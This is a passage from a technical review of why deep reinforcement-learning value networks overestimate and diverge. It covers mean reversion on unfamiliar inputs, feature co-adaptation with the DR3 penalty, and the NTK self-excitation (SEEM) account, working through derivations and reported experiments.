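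For value networks, the division suggests that the constant account fits an agent that reads a game screen better than one that reads a few joint angles and speeds. The account may fail even with screens. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes value networks that overfit their own targets and gave wrong, highly variable estimates, mainly because of changes in the image. This shows that image inputs alone do not keep value estimates steady, but the evidence covers only small changes to an image, not states far from the data.

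### A constant that moves

Kang and colleagues trained on fixed labels, so each network had one constant for the whole of training. With bootstrapped targets and squared loss, the optimal constant at any moment is

c* = mean reward + γ × mean estimate at the next inputs

and it changes whenever those estimates do. Take the extreme case in which every next input is so unfamiliar that the network returns the current constant, c. Fitting the targets then replaces c with r̄ + γc, where r̄ is the mean reward. With r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a start at zero, the constant goes to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards r̄/(1 − γ) = 10. It drifts a long way from its first value, but it settles at what an agent would earn by collecting the average reward forever. (This derivation, which ignores the ends of episodes, is an inference from the definitions.)

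Falling back to a constant therefore cannot produce the worst failures. Sims and colleagues saw estimates exceed 10¹⁰ with rewards of about 4 per step. At γ = 0.99, the same formula gives 400 for those rewards. For estimates to grow without limit, the network must score the next inputs well above the constant. If those scores averaged 1.2 times the constant, each round at γ = 0.9 would multiply the constant by about 1.08, apart from the added reward.

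Maximization can produce high scores even if predictions usually fall back to a constant. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate searches its action inputs for large outputs. This search is more like an adversarial attack than a corruption such as blur, and adversarial inputs are one of the two known exceptions to the hypothesis. The hypothesis is probably more reliable for states that the agent meets by accident than for actions that it selects.

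It is also uncertain which average the constant follows. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to predict a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. Half the training answers on familiar subjects were correct. When all the training answers on unfamiliar subjects were correct, predictions for new unfamiliar questions moved towards 1, and when all were incorrect, they moved towards 0. The constant therefore followed the average reward of the unfamiliar training examples rather than the overall average. Kang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining and expect networks without it to fall back on their whole training distribution. Most value networks are not pretrained.

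In reinforcement learning, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) assumes that values at extremely unfamiliar inputs are near zero, which matches the optimal constant only if the targets also average about zero. In *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) set the final bias of ten networks to 3 and trained them on a simple regression task with one input variable. Away from the training points, the predictions did not stay near this starting value, and they differed widely between networks. With only one input variable, there may be no shared constant to fall back to.

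No published experiment appears to have tested the hypothesis directly on a value network, and Kang and colleagues left Q-learning to future work. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* provides the closest measurement, reporting similar values for familiar and unseen combinations. That network was trained by conservative Q-learning, an offline method designed to lower the values of unsupported actions. The values would be similar if predictions fell back to the mean, but also if the network failed to distinguish new states from old ones. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to check whether the values of unfamiliar states move closer together as the states become less familiar, and whether those values follow the mean target as it changes during training.

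## The view that bootstrapping enlarges and aligns the features

Neither of the accounts so far can explain the worst failures by itself. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues argued that bootstrapping changes the features, which could explain the missing growth. They claim that as training continues, the dot product φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) between the features of the state-action pair being trained and those of the pair in its target keeps growing, although no term in the loss rewards this. They call the effect feature co-adaptation.

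A larger dot product strengthens the last layer's part of the NTK between the two pairs, but this growth may not show in the values. For example, w = (1, 2) and φ = (3, 1) give a value of 5. If training doubles every feature vector and halves the weights, the value is still 5, but every feature dot product is four times as large. The last layer's contribution to how one update changes the values of other inputs is also four times as large.

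### Four ways to choose the next action

Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on 1% of the experience that a deep Q-network had collected on each of two Atari games. They compared four training targets.

| Method | Training target | Next pair in the data? | Feature dot products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | the recorded return | no next pair | settle at a low value |
| Offline SARSA | reward plus discounted value of the action recorded next | yes | settle quickly and stay low |
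| TD-learning | the same, with next actions drawn from the policy that collected the data | not always | keep rising |
| Q-learning | the same, with the highest-valued next action | not always | keep rising |

The first three methods all estimate the value of the policy that collected the data, so their features cannot differ because of what they estimate. Offline SARSA bootstraps, but its features behaved like those of regression, so bootstrapping alone does not explain the difference. TD-learning drew its next actions from the policy that collected the data, so out-of-distribution actions are not needed to produce the difference. The remaining explanation is that some of TD-learning's next actions were out-of-sample.

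In the Q-learning run, the average value over the dataset levelled off while the dot products became extremely large, so their growth is not just a symptom of value divergence. The TD-learning run, however, eventually became unstable and produced wrong values. In further tests of a deep Q-network and conservative Q-learning (CQL) on five games, the dot products generally kept rising while average values stayed level. The exception was *Seaquest*, where the deep Q-network's values diverged after the dot products had started to rise.

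A smaller experiment isolated the choice of next action more cleanly. In two maze worlds, Kumar and colleagues collected 256 transitions with a policy that took the best action 70% of the time. TD-learning used that policy's exact probabilities to average its targets over all next actions, while offline SARSA used the recorded next action. The two methods' dot products rose together at first, but then TD-learning's grew faster while SARSA's levelled off or fell.

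This reading requires the recorded next pair to be trained too, and Kumar and colleagues state that it is in the dataset. But if the 1% sample consisted of scattered single transitions, then, judging from the sampling rate, about 99% of the recorded next pairs would be missing from it, and offline SARSA would also be bootstrapping from untrained pairs. Its low dot products would then need another explanation, perhaps that it uses one fixed next action for each transition.

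### How noise selects among solutions

A large network has far more parameters than there are transitions, so many parameter settings fit every target exactly. Kumar and colleagues asked which of these settings remain stable when each update also carries random noise:

θ ← θ − η g(θ) + η ε, with g(θ) = Σᵢ ∇Qᵢ (Qᵢ − rᵢ − γQᵢ′)

Qᵢ is the value of the pair that transition i trains, Qᵢ′ is the value of its next pair, and η is the learning rate. The noise ε is Gaussian with covariance M and stands for the randomness of training on small batches. Let θ* be a setting that fits every target, so that g(θ*) = 0, and let ν be the displacement θ − θ*. Expanding the update around θ* gives

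ν ← (I − ηG)ν − (η/2) ∇G[ν, ν] + ηε, with G = Σᵢ ∇Qᵢ (∇Qᵢ − γ∇Qᵢ′)ᵀ

The matrix G describes how the updates move a network displaced from θ*. With n transitions, G can act in at most n directions of parameter space. The network returns to θ* in those directions if every nonzero eigenvalue of G has a positive real part and the learning rate is small. This is the first stability condition in their Theorem 3.1.

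There is no pull in the remaining directions, so the small second-order term ∇G[ν, ν] determines the motion there. The noise pushes ν both ways equally often, so ν averages roughly zero, but the squares and products of its components have nonzero averages, which form a covariance matrix Σ. The second-order term therefore averages to a steady push, which accumulates where nothing opposes it. The second condition is that this push is zero at θ*. Kumar and colleagues write the push as the slope of a function R, called the implicit regularizer because it acts like a penalty even though none was added to the loss.

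The idea comes from supervised learning. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) described the same division between directions where a restoring force limits the noise and directions where drift can build up. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee proved that gradient descent with noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharp minima.

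An invented two-parameter example shows the effect. Let the prediction be a·b and the only label be 1. Both (a, b) = (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) fit the label exactly. The squared norm of the prediction's gradient is a² + b², which is about 16 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), so the same jitter in the parameters changes the prediction much more at (4, 0.25). Label noise gradually moves the parameters along the curve of exact fits towards (1, 1).

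For TD learning, Kumar and colleagues simplify by setting Σ to the identity matrix and obtain

R(θ) = Σᵢ ( ‖∇Qᵢ‖² − γ ∇Qᵢ·∇Qᵢ′ )

where ∇Qᵢ′ counts as a constant, just as the target does in the update. The first term is the supervised one. The second exists only with bootstrapping, and its minus sign means that a larger dot product lowers R. For the last-layer weights, the second term is −γ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′), which contains the quantity that rose in the experiments. If the features are fixed, R is a constant, so the effect requires a network that can change its features.

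### Why seen next actions restrain the growth

In the ideal case of offline SARSA, the next pairs are the trained pairs in a different order. The dot product of two vectors is at most the average of their squared norms, so the sum of dot products cannot exceed the sum of squared norms, and R is at least (1 − γ) Σ‖∇Qᵢ‖². Larger gradients raise this lower bound, so minimizing R means shrinking them. Kumar and colleagues therefore predict that offline SARSA will behave like regression.

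A next state-action pair outside the data appears only in the second term, so the formula doesn't penalize the length of its gradient. When γ is 0.9, ∇Qᵢ has length 1 and ∇Qᵢ′ points the same way, the transition contributes 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to R if ∇Qᵢ′ has length 1, and 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 if it has length 3.

The regularizer directly accounts for alignment but not for unlimited growth in length, a gap that the paper does not discuss. Because ∇Qᵢ′ is treated as a constant, the regularizer acts directly only on ∇Qᵢ. For a fixed ∇Qᵢ′, the expression is lowest at ∇Qᵢ = (γ/2)∇Qᵢ′, which points in the same direction but is less than half as long. The gradients can grow without limit only if the changes at trained pairs also lengthen the gradients at next pairs, through the parameters they share.

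The second reason is an apparent error in the proof. Kumar and colleagues derive a push equal to the slope of ½‖∇Qᵢ‖² − γ∇Qᵢ·∇Qᵢ′, but their formula for R omits the ½. Restoring it doubles the relative weight of the bootstrapping term. It also changes the lower bound for next state-action pairs that appear in the data to (½ − γ) Σ‖∇Qᵢ‖², which is negative at the usual discount factors and so no longer limits the gradient norms.

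The contrast between seen and unseen actions survives if one looks at the push itself. It moves each ∇Qᵢ towards γ∇Qᵢ′, a shortened copy of the next pair's gradient. When every next pair is also a trained pair, each gradient moves towards a shortened copy of another, and all of them shrink. The gradient of an unseen next pair has no such target of its own, so it need not shrink. (This repair is heuristic, since it treats the gradients as if training could change each one separately.)

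### What the derivation assumes

Theorem 3.1 describes a network whose TD errors are at or very near zero on every transition in the dataset. It does not cover earlier training, when errors are large, or runs whose values are diverging. It also leaves out the target network that most implementations use.

The target network's delay has an effect the theory does not explain. In another maze test, Kumar and colleagues varied the interval between target network refreshes from 5 to 500 steps. The dot products fell when the interval went from 5 to 10 steps, then rose rapidly at much longer intervals. With CQL, the longest interval again produced the largest dot products. Kumar and colleagues had expected a slower target to help and left the result as an open question.

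The other major assumption is that the noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and confined to the same n directions in which G acts, and that the main directions of its covariance matrix roughly align with those of G. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the true covariance is unknown in practice. The proof also assumes that the second and third derivatives of Q with respect to the parameters change smoothly. In a ReLU network even the first derivative jumps when a unit switches on, so the theorem does not strictly cover the networks in their experiments.

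A different kind of noise can make TD learning more stable. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, studied very wide two-layer networks with equal noise on all parameters and a penalty on large weights. Together, the noise and the penalty pull the network towards the best fit for the current target at a rate ρτ, while a constant L measures how strongly the moving target disturbs that fit. If ρτ exceeds L, the network converges exponentially to a single solution, though its values are somewhat biased.

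In that setting, the weight penalty acts in every direction, so no direction is free for the drift that Kumar and colleagues describe. Settai and colleagues also assume smooth units with bounded outputs, so their network's values cannot grow without limit. Their theorem shows that the harm in the 2021 account comes from a particular kind of noise and network, but it does not establish what happens to unbounded ReLU features.

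### What follows when the features are fixed

To show why large dot products could be harmful, Kumar and colleagues analysed TD learning on features that no longer change, with only the weights w still training. Their Proposition 3.2 states that training does not converge if

Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′) ≥ (1/γ) Σ ‖φ(s, a)‖²

where both sums run over the dataset. Convergence requires all eigenvalues of the matrix Σ φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ to have positive real parts. Those real parts add up to Σ‖φ‖² − γ Σφ·φ′. If the total is zero or negative, at least one of them is not positive.

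The two-state example behind the deadly triad fits this rule. Its features are 1 and 2, so their dot product is 2, and training fails when γ is at least ½, because 1/γ is then no greater than 2.

The condition depends on relative length. If the features on both sides are equally long, even perfect alignment makes the left side only Σ‖φ‖², which is less than the right side. At γ = 0.99, the next features must be at least about 1% longer, measured by their root-mean-square length. Making all features ten times as long multiplies both sides by 100 and changes nothing. A rising dot product therefore does not show that a network is nearing this threshold. (These consequences follow from the proposition, but Kumar and colleagues do not draw them, and they report the dot products without this ratio.)

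The proposition's condition is sufficient for training to fail, but not necessary. In *Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) built a Q-learning problem with two transitions and one weight per action, where two settings of the weights give zero TD error. They first trained by full gradient descent, which also differentiates the target, and reached one of these solutions. When they switched to the usual semi-gradient update, the weights moved to the other solution and settled there. A network with 100 hidden units behaved similarly.

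At the solution that training abandoned, one transition has a feature of 0.1 at the trained state and about 0.161 at the next state. With γ = 0.9, the dot product of these features, 0.0161, exceeds 0.1²/0.9 = 0.0111, which makes that action's weight unstable. The sum over both transitions is still below the proposition's threshold. This calculation uses the paper's numbers but does not appear in the paper. The result supports the general idea that TD learning favors some zero-error solutions over others. Here the first stability condition produces that preference, even without noise.

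### Growth by length and growth by alignment

A dot product is the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

φ·φ′ = ‖φ‖ ‖φ′‖ cos(φ, φ′)

Kumar and colleagues measured the cosines separately. On five Atari games, the cosines were close to 1 for all the base methods and did not indicate when performance would fall. On the simulated robots Ant and Walker2d, the cosine rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. On Hopper, it fell during training while the dot product kept growing. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, any later growth in the dot product on Atari, Ant and Walker2d must come mainly from longer feature vectors. On Hopper, all of the net growth must come from length, because the cosine fell. The high cosines on Atari are also unsurprising, because consecutive screens look alike and ReLU features are never negative.

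The two kinds of growth have different consequences for unsupported values. Suppose that the features of the next pair point the same way as those of the trained pair and are c times as long. With shared weights,

Q(s′, a′) = c · Q(s, a)

whatever the weights are. If c = 1, the network cannot distinguish the two pairs, and the unseen action inherits the value of the recorded one. If c is greater than 1, it gets a value further from zero, so positive values rise and negative values fall. If c is also greater than 1/γ, the estimates grow without limit, just as they would if next inputs scored well above the optimal constant. (This is an inference from the definitions.) On this account, alignment ties the value of an unvisited input to its predecessor, and runaway growth needs longer features on the unvisited side.

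Alignment can still contribute to overestimation when the agent maximizes over actions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes this in networks with one output per action, using the game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, as the example. If s and s′ have similar features, a reward that raises Q(s, a) also raises Q(s′, a), but not the values of the other actions at s′, which have separate weights. After enough updates, a can become the highest-valued action at s′, and its inflated value then enters the target for Q(s, a).

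Separate last-layer weights for each action also complicate the Atari evidence. In such a network, the last-layer gradients of (s, a) and (s′, a′) overlap only if a and a′ are the same action. If the actions differ, the feature dot product can be large while the last layer contributes nothing to the NTK, although the earlier layers still connect the two values. (This too is an inference.) The feedback account of Yue and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the NTK of the whole network.

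### The DR3 penalty

If the second term of the regularizer does the damage, an opposing term in the loss should help. Kumar and colleagues call theirs DR3:

loss = usual loss + c₀ Σ φ(s, a)·φ(s′, a′)

The coefficient c₀ sets the strength of the DR3 penalty. The penalty uses only the last layer and replaces Σ with the identity matrix, because the full version is slow. A version based on label noise took about eight days to run 50 iterations, and its learning curves were almost the same as DR3's in four of five games. The derived regularizer treats the features at the next state-action pair as constant, but DR3 lets gradients flow through both feature vectors, so it also directly discourages long features at the next pair. Blocking the gradient through the next pair's features gave slightly lower scores.

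They tested the penalty on 17 Atari games with two offline methods, CQL and random ensemble mixture (REM), which trains on random averages of 200 value estimates. The scores below are normalized to make games comparable, averaged over all of training, and taken from the middle half of the runs.

| Atari data | CQL | CQL + DR3 | REM | REM + DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, sampled at random | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
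| 5%, sampled at random | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| first 10% collected | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the six comparisons. The difference was often larger at the end of training. On the 5% data, for example, REM finished at 3.9 without the penalty and 74.8 with it. For CQL, however, the intervals for the final scores on the 1% and 5% data overlap.

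The gains were uneven across games. On the 5% data, adding DR3 to CQL lowered the final score in *BeamRider* from 1,898 to 786 but raised it in *DemonAttack* from 4,056 to 8,517. On the 1% data, DR3 cut the *DemonAttack* score from 1,970 to 386. Kumar and colleagues chose c₀ using five of the 17 test games, so the test was not fully separate from the tuning.

In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL for 2 and 3 million steps at three times the usual learning rate, which they count as six and nine times the normal amount of training. Each score is the mean of three runs.

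| AntMaze task | CQL, 2M | CQL + DR3, 2M | CQL, 3M | CQL + DR3, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 84.0 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| umaze-diverse | 45.7 | 40.7 | 36.3 | 52.0 |
| medium-play | 24.0 | 73.0 | 16.0 | 71.3 |
| medium-diverse | 32.7 | 67.0 | 48.3 | 61.7 |
| large-play | 3.3 | 28.0 | 0.3 | 26.3 |
| large-diverse | 1.3 | 25.7 | 0.0 | 28.3 |

Adding DR3 to CQL raised the mean score over the six tasks from about 32 to 53 at 2 million steps and from 31 to 55 at 3 million (calculated from the table). It helped little in the smallest maze. In medium-play, the standard deviation for CQL alone was about 28 points at 2 million steps, so that baseline is very uncertain. But the AntMaze results taken together were statistically significant, and a run with DR3 had an estimated 83% chance of beating one without it (confidence interval 70% to 96%).

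In the experiment closest to the theory, Kumar and colleagues loaded a value network that played well and had small feature dot products, then continued training it offline. With both a deep Q-network and CQL, performance began to fall at once and the dot products rose, while the training loss generally stayed small. In *Asterix*, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 over 100 iterations, but only to about 4,300 with DR3.

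These runs show that ordinary training can move away from a good solution even when the network fits its targets easily, as the theory predicts. They don't establish that larger dot products caused the decline, because the penalty also shrinks features in general, which could help for other reasons. Later failed replications and studies of feature rank have reopened the question of cause.

### A setting in which TD learning builds useful features

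The same kind of update can also improve features. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks in a family of artificial tasks. In these tasks, the expected target is a quadratic function of the d inputs plus a constant for each action, and the network has to learn which quadratic function it is.

They first show that a single update with an informative target moves the hidden weights towards that quadratic. They then compare this full update with one that uses the same data and targets but changes only the output weights and biases. For a large enough network and sample, the full update gives a lower prediction error, and its leading response to the quadratic signal is 2(d + 1) times as large, or 22 times for d = 10 inputs.

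This can work even with inaccurate targets. In a more specialized task with H stages, reward arrives only at the last stage. The network for that stage learns first, and its rough estimates contain enough of the right signal to train the network for the stage before it. All the networks that the signal has reached keep improving together. After K updates, the part of the error due to incomplete training is exp(−λK/16H), where λ depends only on d. The remaining errors come from limited data and network width, and their bound grows with K. The result also excludes any error that is the same for both actions, because such an error does not affect which action the agent prefers.

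This does not refute Kumar and colleagues, because the settings differ on almost every point their account depends on. Li and colleagues analyse the first informative update and a limited number of later ones, whereas Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 describes a network that has already fitted its data. Li and colleagues' agent collects new episodes for every update and chooses actions uniformly at random, so every action eventually appears in the data. All inputs have the same length, which rules out distant inputs, where ReLU features grow with the input's length.

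The most important difference is that each stage has its own network, so the value being trained shares no parameters with the value in its target. The gradient dot product between them is therefore zero, and the bootstrapping term in the implicit regularizer disappears. (This is an inference from the two set-ups.) The theorem shows that training on inaccurate bootstrapped targets can produce useful features, but its set-up lacks the coupling that leads to harmful features in the 2021 account.

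## The view that a feedback loop with distant inputs drives values up

Li and colleagues kept the value being trained and the value in its target in separate networks. An ordinary value network uses the same parameters for both, so a correction to one usually moves the other. If the value in the target moves further than the value being trained, the correction increases the TD error, and the next correction is larger too. In 2023, Yue and colleagues called this loop self-excitation and proposed it as the primary cause of value divergence in offline reinforcement learning.

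### The kernel analysis of 2019

Achiam and colleagues had described such a loop four years earlier. In their account, a network that generalizes too strongly changes the values of state-action pairs missing from the data, and bootstrapping carries those changes into the values of recorded pairs. If the missing pairs' values drift slightly upwards, the targets rise, training raises the recorded values to match, and generalization raises the missing pairs' values again. With weak generalization, the missing pairs' values would stay near their starting point, and the result would be inaccurate but not necessarily divergent.

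They also proved a condition that rules the loop out. For a fixed kernel and a small enough learning rate, Q-learning converges to the correct values if every pair i satisfies

(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ) K_ii ρ_i

K_ij is the NTK between pairs i and j, and ρ_j is the frequency of pair j in the data. At γ = 0.99, the condition limits the combined influence of all other pairs on pair i to 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%, of the pair's influence on itself. A pair missing from the data has ρ = 0, so it fails the condition if any update affects it. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive and concede that this kind of analysis may not explain why TD learning often works.

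Their measurements fit the idea that ReLU networks are prone to the loop. They computed the NTK of untrained networks on 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots, and compared the kernel values between different pairs with each pair's value with itself. The ratio of the first to the second was commonly largest for ReLU networks and smaller for tanh and sine networks. It also rose with depth.

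They then built an algorithm, PreQN, that adjusts each update so that the pairs in a training batch stop interfering with one another. It trained stably without a target network when the units were sine functions, but with ReLU units it occasionally diverged until they lowered the learning rate. A likely reason is that the adjustment covers only the pairs being trained. The next pairs, whose values enter the targets, are outside the batch and still move. (This explanation is an inference.)

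### How one update changes the TD errors

Yue and colleagues derived what happens to those targets. Let X stand for the M recorded pairs, and let X* stand for the M next pairs, each combining a recorded next state with the highest-valued action there. They write the error as estimate minus target,

u = Q(X) − (r + γ Q(X*))

which is −δ in the earlier notation. G(X, X) is the matrix of NTK values among the recorded pairs, and G(X*, X) holds the NTK values between next pairs and recorded pairs. One gradient step on the whole dataset, with learning rate η, has two effects:

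- Q(X) changes by −η G(X, X) u
- Q(X*) changes by −η G(X*, X) u

The change in Q(X) is the intended correction, while the change in Q(X*) moves the targets. The new error is the old one plus the change in Q(X) minus γ times the change in Q(X*), which gives their Theorem 1:

u → (I + ηA) u, with A = γ G(X*, X) − G(X, X)

The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. It also requires the highest-valued actions to stay the same, because otherwise X* changes.

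An eigenvector of A is a pattern of errors across the dataset that each update multiplies by 1 + ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The pattern therefore shrinks if the real part of λ is negative and grows if the real part is positive. The Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure, or SEEM, is the eigenvalue of A with the largest real part. According to Theorem 3, once the chosen actions and the relative sizes of the kernel values have settled, training diverges exactly when SEEM is positive.

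The two-state example of the deadly triad shows how the data affect SEEM. The values there are w and 2w, so the NTK is 1 between state 1 and itself, 2 between the two states and 4 between state 2 and itself. With γ = 0.9 and training on state 1 only, A is the single number 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so SEEM is also 0.8. If state 2 leads back to itself and the data include this transition, each copy of it adds 0.9 × 4 − 4 = −0.4 to the eigenvalue. One copy reduces SEEM to 0.4, two reduce it to zero, and with three the errors shrink. (This calculation is not from the paper.) If state 2 appears only as a successor, no transition offsets the 0.8 and the errors grow.

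Yue and colleagues make the same point about real datasets. Complete episodes help suppress divergence because most next states also get updates of their own. To remove that help, they kept only a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets. All the existing offline methods they tried then showed value divergence, including methods designed to keep the policy close to the data or the values low. Total scores over the nine tasks fell to between about 50 and 150, whereas the best methods average above 90 per task on the full data. The theory predicts this divergence, but the low scores alone are weak evidence for it because thinning the data also removes information the agent needs.

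### Why distant inputs move more

A positive SEEM requires next pairs that respond strongly to updates elsewhere. Unfamiliar pairs can do this because a ReLU network's NTK can grow with distance, whereas the kernels used in statistics usually fade. Yue and colleagues mapped the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network with two-dimensional inputs and 10,000 hidden units. They fixed one point at (0.1, 0.2) and varied the other. A change in the prediction at (0.1, 0.2) moved the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much.

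The cause is that ReLU networks behave linearly at large inputs. An update that slightly changes the slope changes the prediction much more far from the origin than near it. Yue and colleagues prove that, for a two-layer network with a nonzero gradient at x, the NTK between x and λx grows in proportion to λ. They rely on Xu and colleagues' work for the linearity.

The NTK of the two-unit network from the straight-line account, f(x) = relu(x) − 0.5·relu(x − 0.5), is simple enough to calculate by hand. Between x and the edge of the data at 1, it is 2.75x + 1 for any x above 0.5, counting the gradients of the two output weights, two input weights and two hidden biases.

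| x | NTK with the edge point, k(x, 1) | Ratio to k(1, 1) | Change in f(x) when an update raises f(1) by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.73 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 14.75 | 3.93 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 28.5 | 7.6 | 0.76 |

A robot's motor commands cannot go this far out, but the agent can still push them to the limit of their range. In runs where values diverged, Yue and colleagues measured the ratio of an action's length to the length of actions at the border of the action set. The ratio was close to 1 for the actions the agent chose and far lower for the actions in the data.

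They also explain why the chosen actions stay at the border. They found that once training is diverging steadily, the action with the highest value also has the largest total NTK with the dataset. Each update therefore raises that action's value more than any other's, so it stays the highest. The updates keep raising the recorded values toward the values at the border, but those keep rising too.

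The factor of 4.5 is not typical of a robot task, because the point (4, 4) is about 25 times as far from the origin as (0.1, 0.2), and consecutive pairs in a locomotion dataset differ far less. However, values can diverge with a much smaller factor.

### One transition, step by step

With a single transition, A is a scalar. Let c be the kernel ratio k(x*, x)/k(x, x), and scale the kernel so that k(x, x) = 1. Then A = γc − 1, which is positive when c exceeds 1/γ.

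If c = 4.5, γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.01 and the target is 1 above the estimate, the update raises the estimate by 0.01. It also raises the next pair's value by 0.045, which raises the target by 0.04455. The error is now 1.03455, so A is 3.455. If the kernel stays the same, the error doubles in about 20 updates.

| Kernel ratio c | A at γ = 0.99 | TD error at step size 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.703 | halves in about 98 updates |
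| 1 | −0.01 | halves in about 6,900 updates |
| 1.0101 (1/γ) | 0 | stays the same |
| 2 | 0.98 | doubles in about 71 updates |
| 4.5 | 3.455 | doubles in about 20 updates |

The threshold is so close to 1 that a slightly longer next input can cross it. In the two-unit network, training only at x = 1 with a next input beyond about 1.014 would make the values diverge. Most value networks still train without diverging, so the other transitions must usually counteract the loop, as the transitions from state 2 did in the two-state example. SEEM takes all the transitions into account.

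The same arithmetic works in both directions. If the target starts 1 below the estimate, both values fall, and the target falls faster. Maximization breaks this symmetry. The chosen action has the largest NTK with the dataset, so when values fall, it loses the most, and another action soon becomes the highest-valued one and replaces it in the target. When values rise, the chosen action gains the most and keeps its place. An agent that maximizes should therefore suffer runaway overestimation much more often than runaway underestimation, whereas plain evaluation of a fixed policy could diverge either way. (The calculations in this subsection and the argument about sign are inferences from Theorem 1, not results in the paper.)

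### How fast the values grow

If the kernel stayed the same size, the error would grow exponentially. In a neural network, the kernel grows along with the values. Yue and colleagues' Lemma 1 states what happens when every parameter of an L-layer ReLU network is multiplied by c, as long as the biases are negligible:

- the outputs grow by a factor of c^L
- the gradients grow by c^(L−1)
- the NTK values grow by c^(2L−2)

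They checked this on a three-layer network taken from a diverging run. Multiplying its parameters by 10 multiplied the output by 999.78, the gradient by 100.001 and the NTK by 9,999.84, close to the lemma's factors of 1,000, 100 and 10,000.

The size of the kernel therefore grows like ‖u‖^(2−2/L), and the error grows at a rate proportional to ‖u‖ times that factor. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the solution is

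‖u‖ ∝ 1/(1 − C′ληt)^(L/(2L−2))

where t counts updates, λ is the SEEM value and C′ is a constant that depends on the run. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(C′λη), so the error becomes infinite after a finite number of updates. With two layers, the kernel grows in proportion to the error, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 updates, the next ones take 10, 5 and so on, and the error has grown past any limit by the 40th update.

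Yue and colleagues tested this in an artificial world where values explode slowly enough to record. An agent moves around a plane in steps of 0.01, choosing among eight directions. All rewards are zero, so every true value is zero as well. The dataset was 100 random state-action pairs, and the network had two layers with 200 hidden units. With two layers, 1/‖u‖ should fall in a straight line. A line fitted to updates 450 to 500 gave

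1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144 t

which predicts a crash at update 605. They continued training, and at that update the network's parameters and predictions stopped being valid numbers. On the fitted line, the error is about 6.7 at update 500, 13 at update 550 and 170 at update 600, so most of the growth comes at the very end.

This match is unusually precise for a theory of neural network training, but it confirms only the shape of the growth, not its cause. The slope of the line came from the run itself. A three-layer network also followed its predicted curve, with 1/Q^(4/3) falling linearly until the crash.

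Most value networks use a different optimizer, Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If a parameter's gradient keeps the same sign, the parameter moves by about the learning rate η per update, however large the gradient becomes. If all P parameters do this, the length of the parameter vector grows by about η√P per update. For 70,000 parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 79 per 1,000 updates.

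An L-layer network's output scales as the Lth power of its parameters, so its values grow like t^L (Theorem 4). The proof assumes that the gradient already points along the parameter vector and shows that steady growth is consistent with Adam's update rule, so it does not explain how a network gets into that state. The experiments agree with the theorem, however. On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, the parameter norm of diverging three-layer networks grew linearly and their values grew as the cube of time, so doubling the length of training multiplied the values by about eight.

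Growth of this kind can reach the sizes that Sims and colleagues recorded. At a cubic rate, a value of 100 at update 5,000 would pass 10¹⁰ at about update 2.3 million. (The starting point is invented.) It also supplies what the straight-line account lacked, a reason for the line to keep getting steeper. In diverging runs, Yue and colleagues found, the parameter vector hardly changes direction while its length increases. By Lemma 1, such a network multiplies its output at every input by the same factor, so the extrapolation slope grows as fast as the values do. An unvisited state that already had a positive value gets a huge positive one, and a state with a negative value gets a huge negative one, even if neither ever appeared in a target. (This consequence is an inference, and it holds only where the biases are negligible.)

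### Tests with the discount factor

The discount factor γ multiplies only the target's part of A, so raising it should raise SEEM. Yue and colleagues trained value networks with several discount factors and counted a run as diverging if its predictions eventually passed a million. SEEM rose with γ, and the runs with positive SEEM were the ones that diverged. Any account that attributes divergence to bootstrapping would predict more of it at higher γ, but only this one also predicts that it begins where SEEM becomes positive.

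They also tracked SEEM during training on simulated robots, using TD3, a common method for continuous control, without its usual averaged target network. Value estimates stayed level until SEEM became large and positive, after which the estimates grew rapidly. Elsewhere they describe the two rises as synchronized, which suggests that SEEM detects divergence more than it predicts it far in advance.

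In one maze run, the values grew while the raw SEEM stayed low, and only a version computed from a normalized kernel showed the rise. The raw measure is also weaker evidence of cause because the NTK gets larger as parameters grow, so divergence itself can inflate a SEEM that is already positive. This problem affects the discount-factor test less because that test depends on the sign of SEEM.

### The link to feature co-adaptation

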